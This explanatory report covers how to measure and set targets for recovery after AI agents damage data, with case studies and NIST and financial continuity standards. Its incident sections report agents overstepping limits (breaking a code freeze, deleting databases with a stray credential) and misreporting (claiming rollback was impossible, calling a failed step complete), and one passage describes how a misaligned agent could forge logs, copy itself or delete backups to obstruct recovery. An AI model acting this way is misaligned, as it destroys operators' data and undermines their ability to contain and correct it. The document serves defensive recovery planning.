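# Measuring how well deployments recover from harmful AI agent actions

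## What recoverability is and how it is timed

Recoverability is how quickly and completely a deployment can return to an acceptable state after an AI agent has done harm in it, for example by changing files, database records, account settings or messages. To measure it, evaluators time the events from the first damage to the last check, then list any damage that could not be repaired.

A company uses an agent to tidy its customer database. At 10:00 the agent starts to overwrite customers' email addresses with wrong ones, at about 300 records a minute. At 10:12 an alert fires and the engineer on duty reads it. She revokes the agent's access at 10:15, after it has overwritten about 4,500 records. She then restores the previous night's backup, re-enters the changes staff had made since, and finishes verifying the records at 13:20. Meanwhile, the billing system, which reads the same database,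 has sent thirty invoices to strangers.

The timing starts at *onset*, the moment the first harmful action takes effect. In the episode that is 10:00.

| Measure | Starts at | Ends when | In the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Onset | Someone or something able to respond knows of the harm | 12 minutes |
| Time to contain | Detection | The agent, and anything it started or delegated to, can do no further harm | 3 minutes |
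| Time to restore | Containment | Someone has verified that the affected systems are in an acceptable state | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| Exposure window | Onset | Containment | 15 minutes |

Each stage can end later than it seems to. If the alert had gone to a mailbox that nobody opened until 10:40, the time to detect would be 40 minutes, even if the monitoring software had logged the problem earlier. If the agent had handed half of its task to a second agent, revoking the first agent's access would not have completed containment until the second agent stopped too. Restoration lasts until the check is finished, which can be hours after the backup has loaded.

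The exposure window gets a name of its own because harm can accumulate during it. Had the alert come six minutes earlier, the agent would have spoiled 1,800 fewer records. Six minutes off the restoration would have saved none, though customers would have had their accounts back a little sooner. (Organizations often set a ceiling on restoration in advance, the recovery time objective or RTO, and another on how much recent work they accept losing, the recovery point objective or RPO.)

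Loading the old copy of the database was a *rollback*, the return of a system to a recorded earlier state, and it had no effect on the thirty invoices already sent. The company can write to the recipients and ask them to delete what they received. That is *compensation*, a further action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. Some recipients will already have read a stranger's bill. This is the *residue*, the harm that remains after rollback and compensation. Recovery times don't measure residue, so a deployment can have excellent times and still leave a lot of it.

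Published figures do not all use these starting points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines time-to-contain as the time from the start of the incident to its containment. Under that definition, the episode's figure is 15 minutes rather than 3, because it measures the exposure window. The abbreviation MTTR is more ambiguous still, since the R can stand for "repair", "recovery", "resolution" or "response" depending on the writer. Comparing two such figures requires knowing when each measurement starts.

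### What an agent is, and what permission leaves open

*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes agent systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real systems or environments. Currently, a large language model does the planning and acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call in the surrounding software, such as "run this command", "update this record" or "send this email". The agent writes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. Each call is small, but the effects add up over many steps.

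Before a tool call goes through, something usually checks that the agent has permission to make it. In the episode the agent did have permission, because updating customer records was its job. Whether anyone can undo the result depends on other facts, chiefly whether some system kept the old value and whether the effect has already spread beyond the operator's control. The same authorized call to the same database causes a minor problem if the database keeps old versions and a serious one if it doesn't. Unauthorized actions can also be easy to undo. If an agent deletes a file it had no right to touch, but the store keeps version history, someone can restore the file in a minute.

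The labels on tools don't fill this gap yet. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has four yes-or-no hints that a tool can declare about itself: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive rather than additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches an open world of outside parties. The "destructive" hint doesn't indicate whether a change can be reversed. Sending an email is additive, but nobody can unsend it once someone has read it, while overwriting a versioned document is destructive but easy to reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a separate label for reversibility, as a complement to restrictions on what an agent can do and expressly not as a substitute for authorization.

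### Careless error and agents that pursue another goal

A *misaligned action*, in the broad sense used here, is any agent action that departs from what its operator or user intended, whether through error or because the agent pursued another goal. The category only partly overlaps with harmful action. An agent that reorders a folder without being asked has taken a misaligned action but done no harm worth timing, while one that faithfully carries out a foolish instruction may do a lot of harm. The cause of the harm doesn't change how recovery is timed, but it can matter a great deal for the repair.

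Public accounts more often describe agents making mistakes than acting with bad intent. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a case from July 2025 in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It moved the files one at a time to a location that did not exist, which destroyed them, then looked at the empty source folder and reported the stage complete. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it could not, because its record of where the files were no longer matched the disk. Vanlightly concludes that such an agent may be unfit to do the repair, and that the means of recovery should be separate from it. That seems right even without bad intent, because the mistaken picture of the system that led the agent to cause the damage would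 also guide its repair.

An agent that pursues another goal may also have reason to obstruct recovery. It could lengthen the time to detect by writing false log entries, the time to contain by leaving behind copies of itself or spare credentials, and the time to restore by deleting backups. Relying on the agent's own report of what it changed may be tolerable for careless errors (though the Gemini case is not encouraging), but it is useless against an agent that obstructs recovery. Recovery times measured on honest mistakes therefore don't carry over to failures involving such an agent, which evaluators have to measure separately, without the agent's cooperation.

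Speed is also a weaker indicator of recovery quality as the stakes rise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers incidents in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and it counts a recovery as inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power or closes off later options. The meaning of "acceptable state" is fairly clear for a damaged customer database, but people would have to debate it for incidents on that larger scale.

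### Measures of prevention and measures of recovery

Most published measures of agent safety concern prevention. Attack success rate is the share of hostile attempts, such as instructions hidden in a web page, that get the agent to do the harmful thing. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Developers of filters and permission checks report the share of bad actions their tools block. *SoK* also defines the unsafe action rate, which is the fraction of test scenarios that trigger a policy violation, and the policy adherence rate, which is the fraction of executed actions that comply with policy.

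All of these are proportions, and none of them covers what happens after harm begins. An agent that takes 1,000 actions and breaks policy in ten of them has an adherence rate of 99%, whether it misfiled ten notes or deleted ten databases. Recovery measures start from the harm and track how long it took someone to notice, how long until it stopped, and how much was restored. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between enforcement, which acts on an action before it occurs, and isolation, rollback and compensation, which deal with its effects afterward.

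Measures of prevention and measures of exposure can rank deployments in opposite orders. Suppose two deployments each face 1,000 attempted bad actions. The first blocks 99% of them, and the ten that get through each run for two days before anyone contains them, for a total of 480 hours of exposure. The second blocks 95%, and the fifty that get through each last fifteen minutes, for a total of 12.5 hours. The first deployment prevents more bad actions but has almost forty times as much exposure. Which one an operator should prefer depends on what the actions are. If a single action could irreversibly wire the company's cash abroad, containing it within fifteen minutes would not recover the money, so the operator would have reason to prefer the deployment that lets fewer actions through.

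Research has focused much more on preventing harmful actions than on recovering from them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep memory, permissions and other state from one task to the next. It found 27 that expose any rollback mechanism and none that reports how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The paper also points out that OSWorld and AndroidWorld, standard test environments for agents operating desktop computers and phones, check whether the final state is the desired one but not whether anyone could recover from a wrong one. It describes its collection as a scoped map, not a census, so the count shows an imbalance but shouldn't be treated as an exact rate for the whole field.

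One exception, *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), shows how much a recovery figure depends on its denominator. It describes a system that inspects the environment after an agent's tool calls, using rules in ordinary language with conditions such as a sensitive file having ended up in an unprotected directory. If a rule's condition holds, the system has the agent contain the harm and repair it. Xiao, Sun and Chen tested the system on a code-writing agent, a simulated household robot and a web-browsing agent. It took about 7 to 12 seconds to decide that an incident had occurred, and containment and recovery together took about 11 to 26 seconds.

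Those times are very good, but they need careful interpretation. The clock starts when a tool call triggers a rule, so the figures exclude harm that no rule anticipates. The agent also does its own repairs, an arrangement that the Gemini case calls into question. The reported success rate for remediation, above 90%, excludes incidents for which Xiao and colleagues judged remediation inapplicable because the harm was irreversible. In the tests of the code-writing agent, this applied to 18 of the 25 categories. Some of these are unsurprising, such as posting sensitive files online, but others, such as writing a faulty search pattern into a program, look quite fixable, so the true share of irreversible cases is probably lower than 18 in 25.

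### Recovery-oriented computing

The case for measuring recovery is older than AI agents. Brown and Patterson (2001) argued in a position paper, *Embracing Failure*, that the builders of internet services had put too much effort into avoiding failures and too little into repairing them. They based this partly on scale. Google then ran about 8,000 machines, so a memory fault that struck only 1% of them in a year still took down more than one machine a week. They proposed detecting failures before they spread, regularly testing the repair procedures on the live system (with drills for the human operators), and expecting further failures during the repair itself. They called this approach recovery-oriented computing and described it as a complement to ordinary fault tolerance, for handling failures that other defenses miss.

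It became a joint project of Berkeley and Stanford, which David Patterson and Armando Fox led from 2001 to 2006. Its best-known statement is the 2002 paper by Patterson, Brown and colleagues, in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, which treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with and not as problems that someone will eventually solve. The quantitative argument rests on the standard formula for availability, the fraction of time that a system is up:

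$$A = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long a system runs on average before it fails, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long a repair takes on average. Availability is MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR), so a system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs 10 hours for each repair has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. Halving the repair time raises this to 1,000/1,005, or 99.5%. Doubling the time to failure has the same effect (2,000/2,010), because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) stated that a tenfold cut in repair time is worth as much as a tenfold rise in time to failure, and proposed repair time as the primary metric for availability.

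Although the two routes are equivalent on paper, this group favored reducing repair time, mostly because people can measure it. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, noted that disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which hardly any customer could check, while repairs took hours or at most days and anyone could verify how long they took. He added that short failures do less harm than the formula suggests. A 280-minute eBay outage in April 2002 made the news, but one six-minute outage a week, which would have given about the same availability over a year, probably would not have.

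Fox reported that operator error accounted for more than half of outages, and this is the closest parallel with agents. Those operators were authorized to use the system but typed the wrong thing, and an agent with write access is now in much the same position. The project also built an undo facility for a mail server so that administrators could reverse their own mistakes.

Other parts of the idea transfer less well to agents. The project's preferred repair was the reboot, which works because many software failures are transient and a restart returns the program to a known state. Restarting an agent doesn't restore the records it overwrote. Candea and colleagues also observed that physical processes are often irreversible, whereas software can fail and recover within milliseconds without anyone noticing. When an agent can send mail and move money, many of its actions are more like physical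 processes in this respect. The availability formula also misses damage because it counts only hours of service. A system can stay up the whole time an agent is leaking its contents.

Researchers and vendors are now applying the idea of recoverability to AI agents. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should get from a harmful state back to a safe one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) recommends judging agent platforms on containment, repair and recovery time as well as on the attacks they block. Cassidy, an executive at Rubrik, which sells recovery tools, makes the commercial case in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience*.

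## How long recorded incidents took to notice, stop and repair

Many people have publicly described how an AI agent destroyed their data, but few noted the times. The table covers the four incidents with the fullest accounts, and even there more than half of the sixteen time cells have no figure.

| Incident | What the agent did | Duration of the harmful action | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to restore | Residue |
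|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Emptied a live database during a code freeze | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About a day, counted from discovery | No lost records reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and the backups beside it | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | Not reported | About two days, counted from the deletion | No lost data reported, but a weekend of disrupted car rentals |
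| Mythic Society, July 2026 | Deleted files on a Linux system and two Windows drives | About 4 minutes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | About 15% of an archive |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Reset all 22 tables of a live database | Within 10 minutes | A few minutes | Not reported | Not reported | Some content that the backups lacked |

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, whose agent writes software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent nevertheless deleted the live production database, with 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. Lemkin's posts, collected in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), suggest that he found the database empty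 when he returned for a new session. Nobody has published how long it had been empty. The agent told him that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, a day after he first posted about the deletion, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

Lemkin kept using the agent, and it broke another code freeze on 20 July, so his instructions had never contained it. Replit's later decision to keep agents away from production databases by default may have contained it. SaaStr dates that announcement to within 72 hours of the incident but doesn't say when the change reached Lemkin's app.

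In the Mythic Society case, a person had to stop the damage while it was still happening. The society, in Bengaluru, keeps a digital archive of ancient inscriptions and coins. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* retells the project director's technical report. The director had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear some cache folders. A mistake with quotation marks left the folder name blank in the agent's command, so the deletion started at the top of the file system and spread to the attached Windows drives. The agent detected the deletion and tried to kill the process, but a safety filter blocked its commands twice, apparently because it treated them as interference with running work. The director shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. That was the whole exposure window, which the account doesn't divide into detection and containment. Recovery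 software later found the names of the deleted files but only zeros in place of their contents, because the solid-state drive had already cleared the space.

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) recounts a Reddit post by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent ran a command that needs a scratch database but gave it the address of the live one. The command empties the scratch database before rebuilding it, so it erased the live data, then rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that omitted two tables. A few minutes later, the agent reported that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and copies elsewhere, but had to rebuild and refill the site.

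### Three restoration times for one incident

The incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, has the best-documented timeline of the four, but its published recovery times still range from half an hour to two days.

The company's founder, Crane, described the first part of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system, when it ran into mismatched credentials. To fix this, it searched for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but the agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The volume held both the live database and its backups. The deletion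 took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. By then Crane had loaded a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers at their counters, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

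The data was restored on Sunday, about two days after the deletion on Friday afternoon. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying the restoration took 30 minutes. Cooper counts from when the two got in touch. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, gives an outage of 30 hours, which seems to be how old the incident was when Crane published.

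Two days is the figure closest to the time to restore as defined earlier. The old backup got the software running on Saturday, but the system was hardly in an acceptable state without the last three months of bookings. The start of the 30 minutes is also uncertain. Crane told ABC News that the chief executive acted "the moment he found out", but Crane's original post quotes the chief executive replying to the first alert.

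Most of the time was spent finding out that a good copy existed. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site whether or not a customer asks for them. The deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. If the repair itself took half an hour, it was about 1% of the two days. Replit's case looks similar on a smaller scale. The Stack pointed out that the service's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a rehearsal would miss most of the delay if it started with the right backup already identified.

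The harm at PocketOS also occurred at an unusual stage. The deletion was over in seconds, and the harm to the rental companies built up during the restoration. In the earlier example of the overwritten email addresses, nearly all the harm accumulated before containment. For a business that can't operate without its data, a faster restore reduces the harm.

### Where the accounts conflict

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and could not be restricted to one operation or environment. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope available, but conceded that the setup page did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token could delete the production volume, so the dispute matters more for preventing future incidents than for timing this one.

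Their accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane meant the backups stored in the same volume as the database, and quoted Railway's documentation to show that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab meant the off-site copies, which Crane evidently did not know about. According to the OECD entry, the agent deleted "all backups" and caused significant data loss. That is a fair summary of Crane's first post but not of how the incident ended.

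Secondary reports add errors. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, although a different company makes it, and calls Sunday the day after the incident. Crane's account puts the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives Friday's date, 24 April. Using Leib's date would shorten the recovery from two days to one. In the Replit case, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that the service had no rollback and that everything was lost. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but Lemkin himself posted that the rollback restored it.

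The affected person is usually the better source for when someone noticed the problem and what is missing, and the host is usually the better source for which copies existed. Both have a stake in how the incident is described. Crane had already contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post also advertises Railway's safeguards. Crane and Railway both confirm that the data came back, so that fact is about as well supported as anything in these records.

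### Speed, backups and what the agents reported

Several of these agents finished the damage before anyone could have reacted. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds (*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*). The agent had written a cleanup script that mishandled links between folders. At an even pace that is about 468 files a second, so a person who took 30 seconds to react would have lost about 14,000 files, and faster alerts would do little to limit a deletion that takes nine seconds.

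Some cases are slower. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe posted an agent's admission that a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes, long enough for a person to intervene if something had alerted them. The four minutes at the Mythic Society fall in between. The director's intervention there stopped the deletion, and would have stopped it sooner if the agent's own commands had gone through.

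The duration of the harmful action is also a poor measure of the exposure window. PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds, but the agent's token stayed dangerous until someone revoked it, and no account gives the time of revocation. The difference matters because an agent that still has access can repeat a violation, as the Replit agent did when it breached the freeze a second time.

Backups within the agent's reach tended to go with the data. PocketOS had its ordinary backups in the volume that the agent deleted. The September deletion also damaged the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions that developers normally use to undo a mistake, because it was stored on the same machine. What saved people was usually a copy that somebody else held:

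- Railway's off-site backups returned PocketOS's data.
- William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and a syllabus to an agent that was supposed to renumber pages. Baude got them back through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (2026).
- In NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, a venture capitalist's agent deleted more than 15,000 family photos without passing them through the Trash folder. Standard recovery tools failed, and Apple's support staff helped to restore the photos through iCloud.

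Some of these owners seem to have been more lucky than prepared, which is a reason to deliberately keep backups where the agent can't access them.

False statements by agents about what could be restored are less general than the Replit case suggests. The Replit agent's claim about recovery was plainly wrong, and SaaStr writes that it nearly prevented the recovery. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway then reversed the deletion. The agents at the Mythic Society and on the personal website, however, noticed the damage themselves, and the website's developer learned of it from the agent's report.

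One reading of these cases is that an agent can be fairly reliable about what it has just done but unreliable about whether it can be undone. It can see its own commands and their results, but often not the host's backups. SaaStr notes that the Replit agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on rollback. Whoever runs the backups is the person to ask about recovery. An agent can also be wrong about its own actions, as the Gemini agent described earlier was when it lost track of the files it had moved.

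### What the incident record leaves out

These are the incidents that people chose to publicize. A developer who restores a folder from yesterday's backup in five minutes has no story to post, and someone who hasn't noticed any damage can't post one. The public record is therefore short of both the best recoveries and the worst detection times, and an average taken from it would be hard to interpret in either direction. (Leaving out the missing times would distort it further.)

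The recorded incidents are also almost all deletions. An empty database is hard to overlook, but a few hundred wrong prices or an extra account permission can go unnoticed for months. Detection times for deletions therefore probably underestimate how long it takes to notice these subtler kinds of harm.

Nobody can calculate an incident rate from these reports either. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* counts three unrelated reports on a single product's issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026, but not the sessions in those two weeks that ended without damage. All but one of the incidents above whose accounts name the model involved Claude, but this may reflect how many people use it for such work. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex described losing about 240 gigabytes, so the problem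 is not limited to one company's products.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent caused the harm. In siriuswitje (2026), *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, a Railway customer blamed the host's own AI agent for swapping a storage volume for an empty one. Staff replied that the data was still on the volume and that an earlier outage had corrupted it. By then the site had been down for a week, and the suggested repair did not work. A forum user who wrote *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* lost the same folder twice and could not tell whether the agent or the operating system was responsible. Without a log of the agent's actions, neither incident has a reliable start time to measure from.

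Most of the documented causes are ordinary mistakes: misplaced quotation marks, a mishandled link, a live database specified as a scratch one, and a guess that a deletion would affect only the staging copy. The Replit case is the closest to an exception, because SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion and Lemkin had complained of fake data and fake reports. But an agent that didn't know about the rollback feature would have made the same false claim about recovery. None of these incidents clearly involves an agent pursuing a goal of its own. An agent that hid its damage well would probably not appear in the record, so the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

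## Setting recovery targets with continuity-planning standards

Whether a recovery is fast enough depends on what the lost data or system is needed for. Two days without recent bookings was far too long for the car rental companies that used PocketOS, while a museum might go a month without its image archive with little harm. Continuity planners have set limits on recovery time for decades, mostly for fires, floods and power cuts. In a *business impact analysis*, they estimate how the harm grows as a disruption continues, decide when it would become unacceptable, and set a recovery target safely before then.

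ISO 22301 (2019, amended in 2024), the international standard for business continuity management, requires such an analysis, and ISO/TS 22317 (2021) gives guidance on how to do one. The US government's counterpart is NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-34), whose latest revision is by Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010). The ISO and NIST documents differ more in vocabulary than in method.

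### From a list of activities to a target

An online retailer might have a support agent that, every minute, edits 40 records, issues five $60 refunds and sends 10 emails. The retailer's managers would first list the company's activities and what each one depends on. For instance, the warehouse gets its delivery addresses from the records the support agent edits.

Next they choose the kinds of harm that matter to them, such as lost sales or harm to customers, and estimate each one for longer and longer disruptions. If the support system went down, some customers would get impatient in the first hour, but there would be little other harm. By the eighth hour, some parcels would be on their way to addresses that customers had tried to change. After a day, customers would be reversing card payments, and some would leave for good.

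The managers decide that they could not accept the harm for more than 24 hours. This limit is the *maximum tolerable period of disruption*, which NIST calls the maximum tolerable downtime. Setting it requires judgment about the business, so engineers shouldn't do it alone.

The RTO has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable period because the activity returns to normal later than the software does. NIST points out that people may need extra time to process data delayed by an outage. If the retailer needs six hours to clear a backlog of messages, the support system has to be running again within 18 hours.

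The RPO limits how much recent work the retailer can lose, and NIST doesn't count it toward the tolerable downtime. At 40 edits a minute, a backup that is five minutes old is missing up to 200 edits, which staff could re-enter from the message history. A day-old backup is missing up to 57,600, too many to re-enter, so the retailer sets its RPO at five minutes.

NIST's worked example, which uses made-up figures, shows that the kind of harm can matter more than the number of people affected. A halt in invoice processing affects more than 1,000 staff, but the agency can tolerate it for 72 hours. It can tolerate only 30 hours without preparing reports, because the media would report concerns. The computers that support the agency's work have recovery time objectives (RTOs) of 12 to 36 hours.

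A shorter RTO also costs more to achieve. NIST suggests plotting two curves, the cost of a disruption (which rises with its length) and the cost of the recovery system (which falls as the permitted time gets longer), and looking for the point where they cross. That is a handy rule of thumb, but it doesn't always give the lowest total cost. If $D(t)$ is the cost of a disruption lasting $t$ hours and $R(t)$ is the cost of being able to recover within $t$ hours, the total is lowest where another hour of disruption would add exactly as much harm as it saves in recovery costs:

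$$D'(t) = -R'(t)$$

Suppose the retailer expects one disruption, with $D(t) = 500t^2$ and $R(t) = 32{,}000/t$, both in dollars. The curves cross at four hours, where the total is $16,000. The total is lowest at about 3 hours 10 minutes, where it is roughly $15,100, so a recovery target set at the crossing point would be slightly too lenient. In practice, uncertainty about both curves will usually matter more than this difference.

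### Binding targets in finance

Most companies can choose their own targets and miss them without any penalty from a regulator. Financial firms have less freedom, because a failure at one can stop payments or trades at many others.

The strictest well-known target applies to financial market infrastructures, the shared systems that clear and settle payments and trades. In 2012, CPMI and IOSCO, two international bodies of central banks and securities regulators, published principles under which an infrastructure should plan to resume its critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. National or regional rules make these principles binding. In the EU, for example, a 2024 regulation sets a two-hour maximum recovery time for the critical functions of central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and seller in a trade.

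Two hours is a demanding target when the problem is a corrupted ledger. An infrastructure that restarts on time with wrong balances may pass them on to every bank connected to it. In their 2016 guidance on cyber resilience, CPMI and IOSCO kept the two-hour target but told infrastructures to use judgment about when to resume, so that restarting does not increase the risk to themselves or others. In 2022 they reported, as a serious concern, that a few infrastructures did not fully meet expectations for cyber recovery plans based on the two-hour target.

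UK financial regulators focus on the services that customers receive. Banks, insurers and certain other firms must identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the maximum tolerable disruption. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Each tolerance must include a length of time, and firms can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The Financial Conduct Authority's list of scenarios to consider includes the corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data.

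The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to conduct a business impact analysis and to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for their functions. The act itself doesn't set a single time limit for all functions, but it requires checks and reconciliations during recovery to protect data integrity.

A bank's AI agent can put the bank in breach of these rules, even though regulators didn't write them for agents. A UK impact tolerance, for example, applies to a service whatever disrupts it. Financial rules also go further than general continuity planning by requiring firms to recover correct data as well as a running service, so they are a better model for agent deployments than you would expect from the two-hour figure alone.

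### NIST's guidance on recovery

A continuity plan covers how an activity resumes, while an incident-response plan covers how people deal with the cause of the disruption. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., April 2025), the third revision of NIST's incident guidance (SP 800-61r3), organizes its advice around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes. The framework's recovery outcomes include checking backups before using them, verifying restored systems, confirming normal operation, and declaring the end of recovery based on set criteria.

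These outcomes work quite well for damage caused by agents because they emphasize verification. But they include no time limits, so an organization has to take those from its own impact analysis.

NIST is also adapting the framework to AI. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes recoveries of increasing difficulty. A simple one may need only a backup, a software update or new credentials. A harder one may require reverting to older software, and the hardest may require retraining the model completely.

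Most of this concerns repairing the AI system, but the retailer mainly needs to correct its customer records, which retraining the model would not do. For six of the eight recovery outcomes the draft lists, its only advice on securing AI systems is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. One of the six is verifying restored assets and confirming normal operation, which should reveal wrong records. The draft does give containment a higher priority because AI-initiated incidents can move faster than people, but it says the methods of containment stay the same.

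NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April working session, drew on more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Reviewers complained that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices" is ambiguous and can obscure what AI systems need. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for several things, including recovery acceptance tests. NIST preferred to replace the phrase with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations. That is clearer, but it wouldn't tell the retailer how to check its records.

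A second *Discussion Essay* (2026) from NIST, written for a May session, is more useful to operators of agents. Its proposals include rollback, kill switches, and procedures for reissuing credentials and revalidating an agent's behavior after an incident. Operators would also test that containment had worked before restoring the agent's access. The essay offers these only as examples for discussion and again gives no times. A summary of an earlier workshop, published by August (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), still describes the next draft as future work.

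### Whether harm by an authorized agent counts as an incident

An incident-response plan starts only when someone decides that there is an incident, and the usual definitions are hard to apply to agents. FISMA, the US law on federal information security, defines an incident as an event that jeopardizes information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The retailer's agent has authority to edit records, so if it fills them with wrong addresses, it isn't obvious that either part applies.

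Anthropic and Microsoft argued in comments to NIST in March 2026 that FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm, according to the summary in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). Microsoft and many other commenters still wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one.

The existing definitions can cover some cases if read broadly. Permission to update an address arguably doesn't include permission to enter a wrong one, and the Replit agent's breach of a code freeze could count as a policy violation. But a support agent can misread a message and corrupt a record without breaking any policy. Past incidents suggest that such ordinary mistakes cause much of the harm, and a response team should not have to settle a legal question before it revokes the agent's access. The companies' objection seems right on this point.

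NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, partly to identify gaps in its guidance. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories there in *AI Incident Management*. An "AI cybersecurity incident" involves an attack on an AI system, and its working definition again contains the words "without lawful authority". In an "AI-induced incident", the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, but nobody has compromised the system's security.

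The retailer's case fits the AI-induced category but may still get little attention, because a few hundred wrong addresses are neither an attack nor a threat to public safety. Raunak and Cihon proposed updating the cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a particular focus on national security and public safety.

The workshop also left open whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differ from others. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. On 2 November, NIST announced its report on the workshop in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) and still listed an update to SP 800-61 as future work, along with clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users.

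A newer definition drops the test of lawful authority. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, since the agent went outside its task and used a credential it had found in an unrelated file. The mistakes by the retailer's agent probably would not, because the agent made them while doing its assigned job.

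These practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though deployers may use them too. The only practice listed under recovery is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes activity.

A deployer can base its recovery plan on effects without waiting for a better official definition. The plan would then start whenever the agent has put wrong data into records that other people rely on, even if the agent had permission to edit them.

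### When the service stays up but the data is wrong

Continuity standards are mostly written for disruptions like a data center fire, which is easy to notice and stops doing damage once it is out. But an agent that writes wrong data can leave every system running, and it may still be writing it when the repair begins.

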